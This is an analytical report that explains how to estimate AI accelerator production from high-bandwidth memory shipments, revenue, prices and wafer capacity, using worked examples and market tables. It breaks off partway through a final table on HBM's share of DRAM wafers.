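# Estimating AI Accelerator Production from High-Bandwidth Memory Shipments

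## What high-bandwidth memory is and why it can be used to count AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of thin chips stacked on top of one another. Manufacturers mount the stack right next to a processor, where it can deliver data much faster than memory elsewhere on a circuit board. Almost every leading AI accelerator, meaning a chip for training or running AI models, uses HBM. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

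Outsiders do not know exactly how many accelerators the industry builds. Designers such as Nvidia publish revenue for whole business segments but not unit numbers for individual accelerators, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes in its work on chip supply. Analysts can instead make a rough estimate by dividing the total gigabytes of HBM shipped by the gigabytes in each accelerator, though most of the work lies in refining that estimate.

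### How an accelerator is put together

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete packaged device. A count of accelerators is a count of packages, so each package is one unit, however many dies it contains.

The logic dies in the package do the arithmetic, and the HBM stacks beside them hold the data. Thousands of wires must connect them, far more than a circuit board could carry, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A single logic die is limited to about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia chips, so designers who want more computing power place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package.

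Each stack contains dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that connects them to the interposer. Each DRAM die forms one layer, roughly 30 to 50 micrometres thick according to the market research firm TrendForce. SK hynix connects the layers by drilling thousands of microscopic holes through the silicon and running vertical electrodes through them. Stacks with 8 or 12 layers are common, and the tallest now have 16.

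A stack's capacity is the number of memory dies in it times the capacity of each die. Memory makers usually quote die capacity in gigabits. Eight gigabits make a gigabyte (GB), so a 16-gigabit die holds 2 GB. Eight of these dies make the 16 GB HBM3 stack described by Yole Group, another research firm. Twelve make the 24 GB version that SK hynix announced in 2023, which comes in a package the same size as the 16 GB version. Because one stack can hold 50% more than another of the same size, counting gigabytes is safer than counting stacks.

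HBM also comes in generations, from oldest to newest: HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists the speed of one stack as 460 gigabytes per second for HBM2E, 717 for HBM3, 1,024 for HBM3E and 2,048 for HBM4. Counting chips depends much more on price than on speed, because analysts often have to start from revenue and each generation sells at a different price per gigabyte. The mix of generations is also changing. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported that SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026.

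Memory stacks and logic dies are made separately, then joined during packaging. The memory maker processes DRAM wafers, etches the holes and fills them with copper, thins the wafers, and stacks and bonds the dies. A chip manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes the logic dies, then tests and cuts them. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins logic dies and HBM stacks on one base. The accelerator then goes through final assembly and testing before it is sold. In the methodology for its chip-component estimates, Epoch AI assumes that the memory enters packaging about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

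Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. When a package fails, its memory is lost along with its logic. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, and somewhat lower for the more complex CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs. SK hynix tests its stacks before they go to packaging, so stacks that fail those tests are not counted in shipments, and packaging yield covers only later failures.

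### Why gigabytes can stand in for chips

HBM can be used to estimate the number of accelerators because each accelerator contains a known amount of it, it has few other uses, and few companies make it, though each of these reasons holds only up to a point.

Each chip's specification sheet lists its memory capacity. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, the H200 has 141 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. Anyone with the right equipment can check such figures. For example, TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a Hopper package with six stacks of 16 GB, or 96 GB. Specification sheets don't give the product mix, however, and 288 million GB of memory would be enough for either 3.6 million H100s or one million B300s.

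Designers can also change the amount of memory in each accelerator. On its October 2026 earnings call, SK hynix discussed customers who were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) mentions rumours that Nvidia is among them. If the dies stayed the same, each stack would need a third less memory, and an analyst who kept the old figure would count two accelerators for every three that existed. SK hynix expects denser dies in the next generation to make up much of the difference, but analysts still need a memory figure specific to the product and date.

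Unlike the other inputs to AI chips, HBM has few other uses. It costs more per gigabyte than conventional memory and needs advanced packaging, so buyers use it where the bandwidth justifies the expense, alongside GPUs, some CPUs and custom AI chips. Advanced logic wafers are used in a much wider range of products. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably uses more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre family than the four largest AI accelerator designers combined, so counting those wafers would be a poor way to estimate AI chip production.

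But buyers do not always use the memory they buy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset covering Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, has a row called "Other" for supply that it cannot assign to these four companies. The row may include purchases by other designers, unused capacity, suppliers' stocks or model error. It made up more than a third of all HBM in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling ahead of US export controls. HBM shipments can also lead to an undercount, because some accelerators, such as one of Huawei's recent models, do not use HBM.

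HBM has three main suppliers, so an analyst has only three sets of accounts to read, but those accounts do not consistently list HBM separately. Analysts therefore have to estimate even which company sells the most. In October 2026 the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had probably passed SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. China's CXMT and XMC have also begun to make HBM, though in small quantities so far.

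### The formula

With these qualifications in mind, the estimate comes down to one line:

**N = (G × s − ΔI) × y ÷ m**

- N is the number of working accelerators that a designer's suppliers built in a period.
- G is the HBM shipped by all makers in that period, in gigabytes.
- s is the designer's share of those shipments.
- ΔI is the memory that went into stock instead of into finished packages. It is negative when the designer uses up old stock.
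- y is the packaging yield.
- m is the memory per chip, in gigabytes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Memory makers ship 1,000 million GB in a year, and one designer gets half, or 500 million GB. The designer stockpiles 100 million GB, which leaves 400 million GB for packaging. If the packaging yield is 95%, working packages contain 380 million GB. If each package holds 200 GB, the designer has 1.9 million accelerators.

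Changing the inputs one at a time shows which matter most. Lowering the yield to 90% reduces N only to 1.8 million. Changing the memory per chip from 200 to 160 GB raises N to 2.375 million, and so does ignoring the stockpile. If the designer received 55% of the memory, N rises to about 2.14 million. A 10% error in s therefore becomes a 12.5% error in N, because the stockpile is a fixed amount and all the extra memory goes into chips. An analyst with limited time should check shares, stocks and product mix before yield.

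Epoch AI uses the same relationship in reverse. It estimates the number of chips, largely from the designers' revenue, then multiplies by memory per chip and price per gigabyte and divides by packaging yield to get the value of the HBM consumed. It compares the result with the size of the HBM market. Its figures for who used how much HBM are therefore calculated from chip counts, not from memory deliveries. They are useful here mainly because the chip counts and the market size come from different companies' accounts, so a large mismatch would suggest an error.

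### Estimate or upper limit

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. When memory is scarcest, designers put nearly every stack they receive into a package, ΔI stays small, and N closely follows actual production. When packaging or logic is scarcer, unused stacks accumulate. If the analyst cannot see this inventory, the formula gives only the number of chips that the memory would have allowed.

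Setting ΔI to zero and the yield to 100% in the example above gives a strict upper limit of 2.5 million accelerators, compared with the estimate of 1.9 million. This limit holds only if the designer began the year without a stockpile, because memory from earlier years can go into new chips. The problem shrinks over several years, since nobody can use more memory than the makers have shipped in total.

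Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025 and logic was not. Its headline finding is that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Its methodology page gives somewhat lower figures of about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic. Different timing assumptions probably explain some of the gap. For instance, the headline calculation places logic production 16 weeks before shipment, while the methodology page places it 10 weeks before.

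The conclusion seems right for 2025, but the shares alone do not establish it. AI chips would take nearly all HBM even in a glut, because hardly anyone else wants it. The low logic share does show that TSMC could in principle have reassigned other customers' wafers to AI, a reserve that almost did not exist for memory or packaging. Establishing actual scarcity requires other evidence, such as reports that SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

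Epoch AI's quarterly figures suggest that the main bottleneck shifted from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, while their share of HBM stayed between 64% and 68% throughout 2024. Dividing all the HBM of late 2024 by the memory per chip would have overstated these designers' output by more than half. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly. By the last quarter of 2025, the four used 84% of CoWoS supply and 97% of HBM, which made memory a much better guide to production. The quarterly numbers are uncertain, however. Even for 2025 as a whole, the four designers use more HBM than the world produced in about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations.

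In 2026 the picture is less clear, because logic has also become scarce. In January, TSMC (2026) said cloud companies had told it that its silicon was the bottleneck. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, later said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth. By September, the company's two most advanced processes and its packaging were all in short supply, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. TSMC has decided to build another 3-nanometre factory, but volume production is not due until the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. In December, Wei told customers that there were "no extra wafers", Shilov (2026) reports in *Remember his face*.

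Memory is no easier to get. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply and that its DRAM and HBM are in effect sold out through 2029. However, KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital* reports that Hock Tan, who runs the chip designer Broadcom, sees money as the biggest constraint on his company. Claims about demand also deserve some suspicion. Wei said in July that his customers all tell him the truth about their needs, but that the combined total is not accurate. The same could apply to the orders SK hynix receives.

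The move to shorter stacks is better evidence because it reflects customers' design choices. A designer short of packaging or logic dies would gain no extra accelerators by putting less memory in each one. This suggests that for at least some customers, memory was still the main limit on production in the autumn of 2026, and HBM shipments remained a fair guide to what they built. Packaging and logic must have been nearly as scarce. If either becomes the main limit, the earliest sign should be a growing stock of unused HBM, and N is then only an upper bound until that stock is accounted for.

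## Estimating gigabytes shipped from the memory makers' revenue

Memory makers do not regularly publish G, the gigabytes of HBM they ship, so analysts usually calculate it by dividing an estimate of worldwide HBM revenue by the price per gigabyte. Both figures involve guesswork, and the price became much harder to estimate in 2026.

### What the three makers disclose

SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026. These totals also include ordinary DRAM and flash storage, and the company gave no separate amount for HBM. According to 박 (2026), the company had settled HBM prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers and expected the profitability of HBM to move closer to that of ordinary DRAM.

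SK hynix used to disclose more. It said HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, so multiplying its DRAM revenue by those shares gave its HBM revenue.

Samsung reported memory revenue of 140.7 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, again without giving an amount for HBM. It did give some ratios, which 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* reports. HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and reached 60% of all HBM revenue. Samsung also believes its share of the HBM market has caught up with its share of the DRAM market. These ratios would be the same whether Samsung sold $5 billion or $15 billion of HBM, so they cannot produce an estimate, though they can help test one.

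Micron's revenue was $133.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended on September 3, 2026, including $54.2 billion in the last quarter. *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) breaks down that quarter's revenue by business unit, with no separate figure for HBM: $18.0 billion for the core data center unit, $16.3 billion for cloud memory, $13.1 billion for mobile and client devices, and $6.8 billion for automotive and embedded products.

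A year earlier, Micron was giving approximate quarterly HBM figures. Its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in the quarter that ended around February 2025, grew by nearly 50% in the next quarter, and came close to $2 billion in the one after that, as Wang and Newman (2025) also noted in *Micron Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Top Estimates on DRAM and HBM Strength*. These three quarters add up to about $4.5 billion. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) also give an annual figure of $10 billion, but it combines HBM with high-capacity memory modules and low-power server DRAM, so treating it as HBM revenue would considerably overstate Micron's HBM sales.

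Dollar amounts for 2026 have to come from analysts. Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, up 33% and 11% from the previous quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). For Micron, forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) in March averaged $3.7 billion for the fiscal third quarter and $13.2 billion for the fiscal year. Micron has not confirmed either number.

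If Bernstein is right, HBM made up about 8% of Samsung's memory revenue and less than 10% of SK hynix's total revenue. Total revenue is therefore almost useless for estimating HBM sales. SK hynix's total revenue more than quadrupled in a year, mostly because of other products.

Bernstein built its estimate from South Korean export statistics, which list HBM exports by region. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so the region is a fairly good indicator of the company. But exports differ somewhat from sales, and their timing can be uneven. HBM exports from the SK hynix regions almost doubled between August and September, and a shipment delay of a week or two at the end of the quarter could have changed the ranking.

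### From one company's revenue to the world market

Epoch AI needed a quarterly figure for the whole HBM market and had the same patchy disclosures to work with. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a simple solution:

**World HBM revenue = one company's HBM revenue ÷ that company's share of the market**

The revenue figure for each quarter comes from SK hynix or Micron, whichever gave more useful information. Epoch AI multiplies SK hynix's DRAM revenue by the proportion that the company attributed to HBM. The market shares come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research.

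For example, Micron's HBM revenue was just under $2 billion in its fiscal quarter from June to August 2025. Counterpoint put SK hynix's market share at 64% and Samsung's at 15% in the second quarter of 2025, which leaves 21% for Micron. Dividing $2 billion by 0.21 gives a world market of about $9.5 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is also $9.5 billion, but the close match is partly luck, because the market share is from a quarter earlier and Micron's fiscal quarter started and ended a month before the calendar quarter.

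Epoch AI's full series is as follows.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Sum | $18.4 billion | $35.1 billion |

The market more than quadrupled over these two years, but not smoothly. It jumped by half at the end of 2024 and then shrank in early 2025, when HBM shipments reportedly fell. An analyst who split an annual total evenly across four quarters would have missed both changes and assigned many chips to the wrong quarter.

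The annual sums are very close to Micron's figures for the whole market, which are about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs separately estimated $36 billion for 2025. This agreement is limited evidence that the quarterly estimates are accurate, because Epoch AI used the annual figures to check them and keep them consistent, and would not have kept a series that missed badly. Some of the quarterly revenue figures also come from Micron. In addition, an error that moved $1 billion from one quarter to another in the same year would not change the annual total. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter.

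### How errors in market share affect the result

Because the share is the divisor, a share that is a tenth too low makes the market estimate about 11% too high. An error of the same number of percentage points matters more for a smaller supplier. If SK hynix's true share is 50% and an analyst uses 48%, the market estimate is 4% too high. If Micron's true share is 18% and the analyst uses 16%, the estimate is 12.5% too high. For Micron, rounding alone can cause an error of about 3% in either direction, since a published 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%.

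Old shares are more dangerous than rounded ones. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, gives Counterpoint's figures for the first two quarters of 2026:

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung's market share stayed between 21% and 23% for three quarters, then jumped to 33% in the second quarter. An analyst who knew Samsung's exact second-quarter revenue but divided it by the first-quarter share would have overestimated the world market by 57%.

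Different firms can also disagree about the same quarter. Working back from Bernstein's growth rates, second-quarter HBM revenue was about $6.5 billion at Samsung and $6.8 billion at SK hynix, which is nearly a tie. Counterpoint has SK hynix half as large again as Samsung. Combining the two sources therefore gives a different answer depending on the company:

- SK hynix: $6.8 billion ÷ 0.50 = about $14 billion
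- Samsung: $6.5 billion ÷ 0.33 = about $20 billion

Dividing the March forecast for Micron, $3.7 billion for a quarter that ran from about March to May, by 18% gives almost $21 billion. So estimates of the same market using this method can range from $14 billion to $21 billion, even though every input looks reasonable.

A better approach is to add the two Korean companies' revenue together before dividing. Their combined $13.4 billion, divided by the 82% of the market that Micron did not have, gives about $16 billion. This result no longer depends on which of the two sold more, and it would rise by less than 7% even if Micron's share were 23% instead of 18%. However, any error in Bernstein's total, such as HBM that the export statistics missed or counted early, would still make the market estimate wrong by the same proportion.

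Bernstein's third-quarter total for the two Korean companies is $16.3 billion. If Micron kept its 18% share, the world market was about $20 billion. SK hynix's last known share of 50% must have been out of date, because dividing its $7.6 billion by that share gives a world market of $15.2 billion, which is less than the two Korean companies' combined sales.

Samsung's statement about its market share is a rough check on the $20 billion. Samsung's $8.7 billion would be about 44% of the HBM market. Its share of the whole DRAM market was 39.4% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*. The two shares are close enough to be consistent with Samsung's statement, but not close enough to settle whether it passed SK hynix.

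The share also has to be a share of revenue. UBS, for example, expects Samsung to have 41% of the HBM market in 2027 and SK hynix 39%, but those are shares of bits. Dividing revenue by a share of bits would be correct only if every maker had the same average price per gigabyte. Their average prices almost always differ, because HBM4 costs more than older generations and the makers sell it in different proportions.

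### Micron's market figures and their dates

Micron's estimates of the whole market changed a good deal, so they are a less reliable reference point than they seem. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* lists each estimate with the date Micron gave it.

| Date of statement | Market in 2024 | Market in 2025 | Market in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | over $25 billion | |
| December 2024 | $16 billion | over $30 billion | $64 billion |
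| March 2025 | | over $35 billion | |
| June 2025 | about $18 billion | about $35 billion | |
| December 2025 | | about $35 billion | about $100 billion |

Micron's figure for 2025 rose by $10 billion in six months. Its figure for 2024 rose from $16 billion to $18 billion after the year was over, so even figures for past years may change. Mixing statements from different dates can overstate growth. The increase to $35 billion in 2025 is 119% from the old 2024 figure of $16 billion, but 94% from the newer $18 billion. Citations of Micron's figure for 2025 should therefore include when Micron gave it and whether it was an estimate or a minimum.

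Micron also calls these figures a total addressable market, meaning the sales available to all suppliers. For a past year, this should be close to actual revenue, but it still depends on Micron's estimate of its competitors' sales.

There is no equivalent figure for 2026, as Micron did not update its estimates in March or September. In December 2025, it forecast average growth of about 40% a year through 2028, which would put 2026 at $49 billion. That now looks too low. If the estimates above are roughly right, the second and third quarters alone came to about $36 billion. That would leave $13 billion for the other two quarters, when the market was already worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Bernstein's numbers could be too high, but Micron's three-year average was not a precise forecast for 2026.

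### From dollars to gigabytes

Once an analyst has a figure for revenue, the conversion is a division for each generation of HBM:

**G = revenue from HBM3E ÷ price per GB of HBM3E + revenue from HBM4 ÷ price per GB of HBM4**

Any other generation on sale gets its own term. A single average price gives the same total only if the prices are weighted by gigabytes rather than by revenue. For example, suppose HBM revenue is $10 billion, with 60% from HBM4 at $20 per GB and 40% from HBM3E at $10 (invented prices). HBM4 accounts for 300 million GB and HBM3E for 400 million GB, or 700 million GB in total. Weighting the prices by revenue gives an average of $16 and a total of only 625 million GB. The correct average is $14.29, because the cheaper memory makes up a larger share of the gigabytes than of the revenue.

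Applying Samsung's ratios to Bernstein's estimate gives Samsung HBM4 revenue of about $5.2 billion in the third quarter and less than $1.75 billion in the second. Its revenue from older generations must then have fallen by more than a quarter, from at least $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Samsung's total HBM revenue rose by a third over the same period, but the gigabytes it shipped probably rose by much less, since buyers were replacing cheaper memory with more expensive memory.

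The prices are mostly confidential, so Epoch AI takes them from press reports and analysts, using a different price for each generation. For HBM2E, the oldest generation still in its calculations, it uses $12 to $15 per GB. It also estimates that all the components in an Nvidia H200 cost a total of $3,480, which means the chip's 141 GB of HBM3E can cost at most about $25 per GB.

If the average price in 2025 was between $12 and $25 per GB, revenue of $35 billion corresponds to a crude range of 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion GB. The real uncertainty is smaller, because logic and packaging account for part of the H200's cost, and few buyers still wanted HBM2E. Revenue for 2025 is known to within a few percent, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from price.

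### Why prices became harder to estimate in 2026

Memory makers and their customers usually set HBM prices once a year. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Ordinary DRAM prices change much more often and have risen sharply since the second half of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the DRAM industry's revenue grew 59.5% from the previous quarter, while the amount of memory shipped grew only modestly.

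HBM prices did not keep up with those of conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) compares the revenue a maker can earn from one wafer of each product, given its die size, yield and price. In the first quarter of 2026, a 64 GB server memory module made from DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, overtook HBM in revenue per wafer. It also became more profitable than HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found that HBM was selling at almost the same price as conventional DRAM, despite costing about three times as much to make.

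According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026), another reason besides annual pricing was the entry of a new supplier, which weakened the makers' position when they negotiated 2026 prices. By August, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast a dip in the average HBM price for 2026, while ordinary DRAM prices were rising more steeply than they had in years.

This made two shortcuts unreliable. One was to treat HBM as a stable share of a company's DRAM revenue. SK hynix's DRAM revenue was $38.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Applying the 40% share that the company gave for late 2024 would put its HBM revenue at $15.4 billion, more than twice the $6.8 billion that Bernstein's figures imply. The share fell to about 18% because ordinary DRAM became so expensive, which could happen without any fall in HBM shipments. TrendForce noted that HBM made up a larger share of shipments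 at SK hynix than at its competitors, and that this held back the company's average price.

The other shortcut, raising the previous year's HBM price in line with the rest of the DRAM market, would have greatly overstated HBM prices in 2026 and therefore greatly understated the gigabytes shipped. The shortcut is appealing because prices for ordinary DRAM are widely available and HBM prices are not.

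Because the price gap is narrow, HBM's share of DRAM capacity can be used to check the size of the market. TrendForce expected HBM to make up about 8% of all DRAM by capacity at the end of 2025 and 9% at the end of 2026. If a gigabyte of HBM cost the same as a gigabyte of other DRAM, HBM would also have made up 8 to 9% of the industry's $154.7 billion in second-quarter revenue, or $12 billion to $14 billion. If HBM cost 20% more, the range would be about $15 billion to $16 billion. Both ranges are rough, but they fit the combined estimate of $16 billion much better than the $20 billion or $21 billion estimated from Samsung or Micron alone.

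Fixed prices also made changes in shipments easier to estimate. Because the price per gigabyte hardly moved within 2026, revenue from a single generation should have changed roughly in proportion to the gigabytes shipped. The main thing to watch was then the mix of generations.

TrendForce expects HBM contract prices in 2027 to rise to several times their 2026 level, since makers can now threaten to use their wafers for ordinary DRAM instead. The makers' comments are consistent with this forecast but do not include amounts. Samsung sold all of its 2027 supply at its target prices. Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 supply at sharply higher prices. SK hynix says its 2027 terms fully reflect the greater value of HBM4.

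An invented example shows how this could affect an estimate. In the first year, makers earn equal revenue from HBM3E and HBM4. In the second, prices rise by at most about two-thirds, less than TrendForce forecasts, and most buyers move to HBM4.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E shipped | 600 million GB | 200 million GB |
| HBM3E price per GB | $10 | $15 |
| HBM4 shipped | 400 million GB | 840 million GB |
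| HBM4 price per GB | $15 | $25 |
| Total revenue | $12 billion | $24 billion |
| Total shipped | 1,000 million GB | 1,040 million GB |

Revenue doubles while gigabytes grow by only 4%. An analyst who divides the second year's revenue by the first year's average price of $12 gets 2,000 million GB, which is 960 million GB too many. At 200 GB per accelerator, this error adds 4.8 million accelerators to the production estimate.

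Knowing the mix of generations is of limited help if the prices are out of date. Suppose the analyst learns that HBM3E brought in $3 billion in the second year and HBM4 brought in $21 billion, but still uses the old prices. The estimate is then 300 million GB of HBM3E and 1,400 million GB of HBM4, a total that is 63% too high. At the old prices, the new mix and the slightly larger volume would have raised revenue from $12 billion to only $14.6 billion. The rest of the increase, to $24 billion, came from higher prices for the same kinds of memory.

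Micron's fiscal second quarter runs from about December to February, so its first results to include 2027 prices will also include roughly a month of sales at 2026 prices. Multi-year contracts may make the annual price change even less distinct. 권 and 박 report that SK hynix's long-term agreements let prices move with the market within an agreed range, so a price that is correct in January may be wrong later in the year. Estimates based on memory wafers avoid this problem because the number of gigabytes on a wafer does not depend on their price.

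## Estimating output from memory wafers and stacking capacity

An analyst who does not trust HBM prices can start from the factories instead. G is then the product of four physical quantities:

**G = wafer starts × good dies per wafer × GB per die × stacking yield**

Wafer starts are the wafers that enter HBM production in the period, and stacking yield is the share of assembled stacks that work. Suppose a factory starts 100,000 wafers a month, each with 520 dies, and 70% of them work. Each wafer then provides 364 good dies, or 1,092 GB at 3 GB per die. If 89% of the stacks work, that leaves about 970 GB per wafer, or about 97 million GB a month for the factory. The wafer count and both yields are invented.

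### Where the numbers come from

Most public figures for wafer starts come from research firms and the Korean press, and the details usually cost money. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a paid dataset, covers wafer starts and dies per wafer for all three makers. It has a separate entry for core-die wafers, which become the memory layers. This separation matters because every stack also needs a base die. If a maker's wafer figure includes base dies the same size as the memory dies, one wafer in nine holds no memory for 8-layer stacks, and one in thirteen for 12-layer stacks. The correction also differs by company. TSMC makes the base dies for SK hynix's HBM4, according to *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025), while Micron makes its own.

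The number of dies per wafer depends on their area. Patsnap's *The HBM Wars* puts Samsung's HBM3E die at 121 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 584 such dies, but its curved edge cuts through some of them, and a common approximation gives about 520 whole dies. Patsnap is a secondary source, and other makers' dies may differ in size because Samsung makes HBM3E on an older process than they do.

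Capacity per die is the easiest factor to find. Hsu lists 2 GB for HBM2E and HBM3, 3 GB for HBM3E and HBM4, and 4 GB for HBM4E. Samsung's die stayed the same size from HBM3 to HBM3E, so each wafer could hold 50% more memory. HBM4 has the same capacity per die as HBM3E, and Hsu expects HBM dies to keep growing by around 15%. If an HBM4 die is 15% larger than 121 square millimetres, only about 450 fit on a wafer, which then holds 13% less memory than a wafer of HBM3E dies.

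Yield is the hardest figure to find. In May 2024, TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put it at around 50 to 60%, without separating bad dies from failed stacks, so multiplying that figure by a stacking yield could count the same losses twice. Two years later, a Micron executive said HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected but gave no number (Otto, *Micron*, 2026).

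### How stacking yield falls with height

If every layer has the same chance p of bonding correctly, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. The table shows pⁿ for three illustrative values of p.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

Taller stacks waste more memory because one bad layer ruins all the good ones. At 99% yield per layer, a maker that switches from 12 layers to 8 gets about 4% more gigabytes from the same number of dies. At 98% yield, it gets 8% more.

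Real stacks may not follow this pattern exactly. Hsu describes Samsung and Micron heating and pressing each layer as they add it, so each layer brings a new chance of failure. SK hynix stacks all the layers and then melts the solder in a single step, with gentle pressing beforehand for 12-layer stacks. A fault in the melting step could damage many layers at once. Hsu attributes SK hynix's lead in yield to its process, so using the same p for all three makers would probably be a mistake.

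### Wafer starts, TSV capacity and shipments

Through-silicon vias, or TSVs, are the vertical connections in a stack. TSV capacity is the number of wafers a maker has the equipment to etch, fill with copper and thin each month.

Analysts often use TSV capacity in place of wafer starts, as TrendForce did in 2024. But it is only an upper limit, and stack shipments can fall far below it. The end-of-2025 capacities below come from Wang's *How AI Growth Will Drive HBM Demand Beyond 2025* (2025). The 2024 figures are TrendForce forecasts from The Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*, treated here as year-end levels.

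| Wafers per month | 2024 | End of 2025 | Midpoint | Year-end figure too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000 | 140,000 | 7% |
| SK hynix | 120,000–125,000 | 150,000 | 136,000 | 10% |
| Micron | 20,000 | 55,000 | 37,500 | 47% |
| Total | about 272,000 | 355,000 | 314,000 | 13% |

Companies with similar capacity can earn very different amounts from HBM. Samsung and SK hynix had almost the same capacity throughout 2025, but according to Counterpoint, SK hynix earned more than four times as much from HBM as Samsung in the second quarter. Wang explains that Samsung was late to qualify its HBM3E (get customers' approval for it).

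Stacking and testing equipment can also limit shipments. *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix was discussing orders in November 2026 for more machines to bond, cut and test HBM4. An industry source said the plant could add more than 20,000 wafers a month once it was running fully. The company plans to install the machines in the first half of 2027, so adding 20,000 wafers a month to an estimate from January would count memory the plant could not yet make.

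### Year-end rates and yearly averages

Capacity reports usually give the monthly rate a maker will reach by the end of the year. Multiplying this rate by twelve assumes the maker ran at its December rate all year. The last column of the table shows how much this overstates output if capacity grew steadily. The error is small for Samsung, whose capacity was already large, and almost half for Micron, whose capacity was growing fast.

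Production time makes the problem worse. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) describes a plan to reach around 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up about 47%, which implies a starting point of 170,000. There are three ways to count Samsung's wafers for 2026:

- The year-end rate times twelve gives 3.0 million.
- The average of 170,000 and 250,000 gives 2.52 million.
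- If wafers take three months to become stacks, shipments in 2026 come from wafers started between October 2025 and September 2026. With a steady 170,000 a month in late 2025, that is 2.31 million.

The year-end rate is 30% higher than the last of these. It also depends on a plan that may change. Four months earlier, Wang had expected Samsung to stay at 150,000 throughout 2026.

The three-month figure is rough. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished accelerator, about two of which come after the memory enters packaging. It also treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as year-end rates. For Huawei accelerators with Chinese-made HBM, whose production was just starting, these two adjustments together cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

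### How many wafers a gigabyte of HBM needs

HBM takes up a much larger share of DRAM wafers than of DRAM bits. TrendForce published estimates of both shares in June 2026, and the last row of this table follows from them.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of the top three makers' DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
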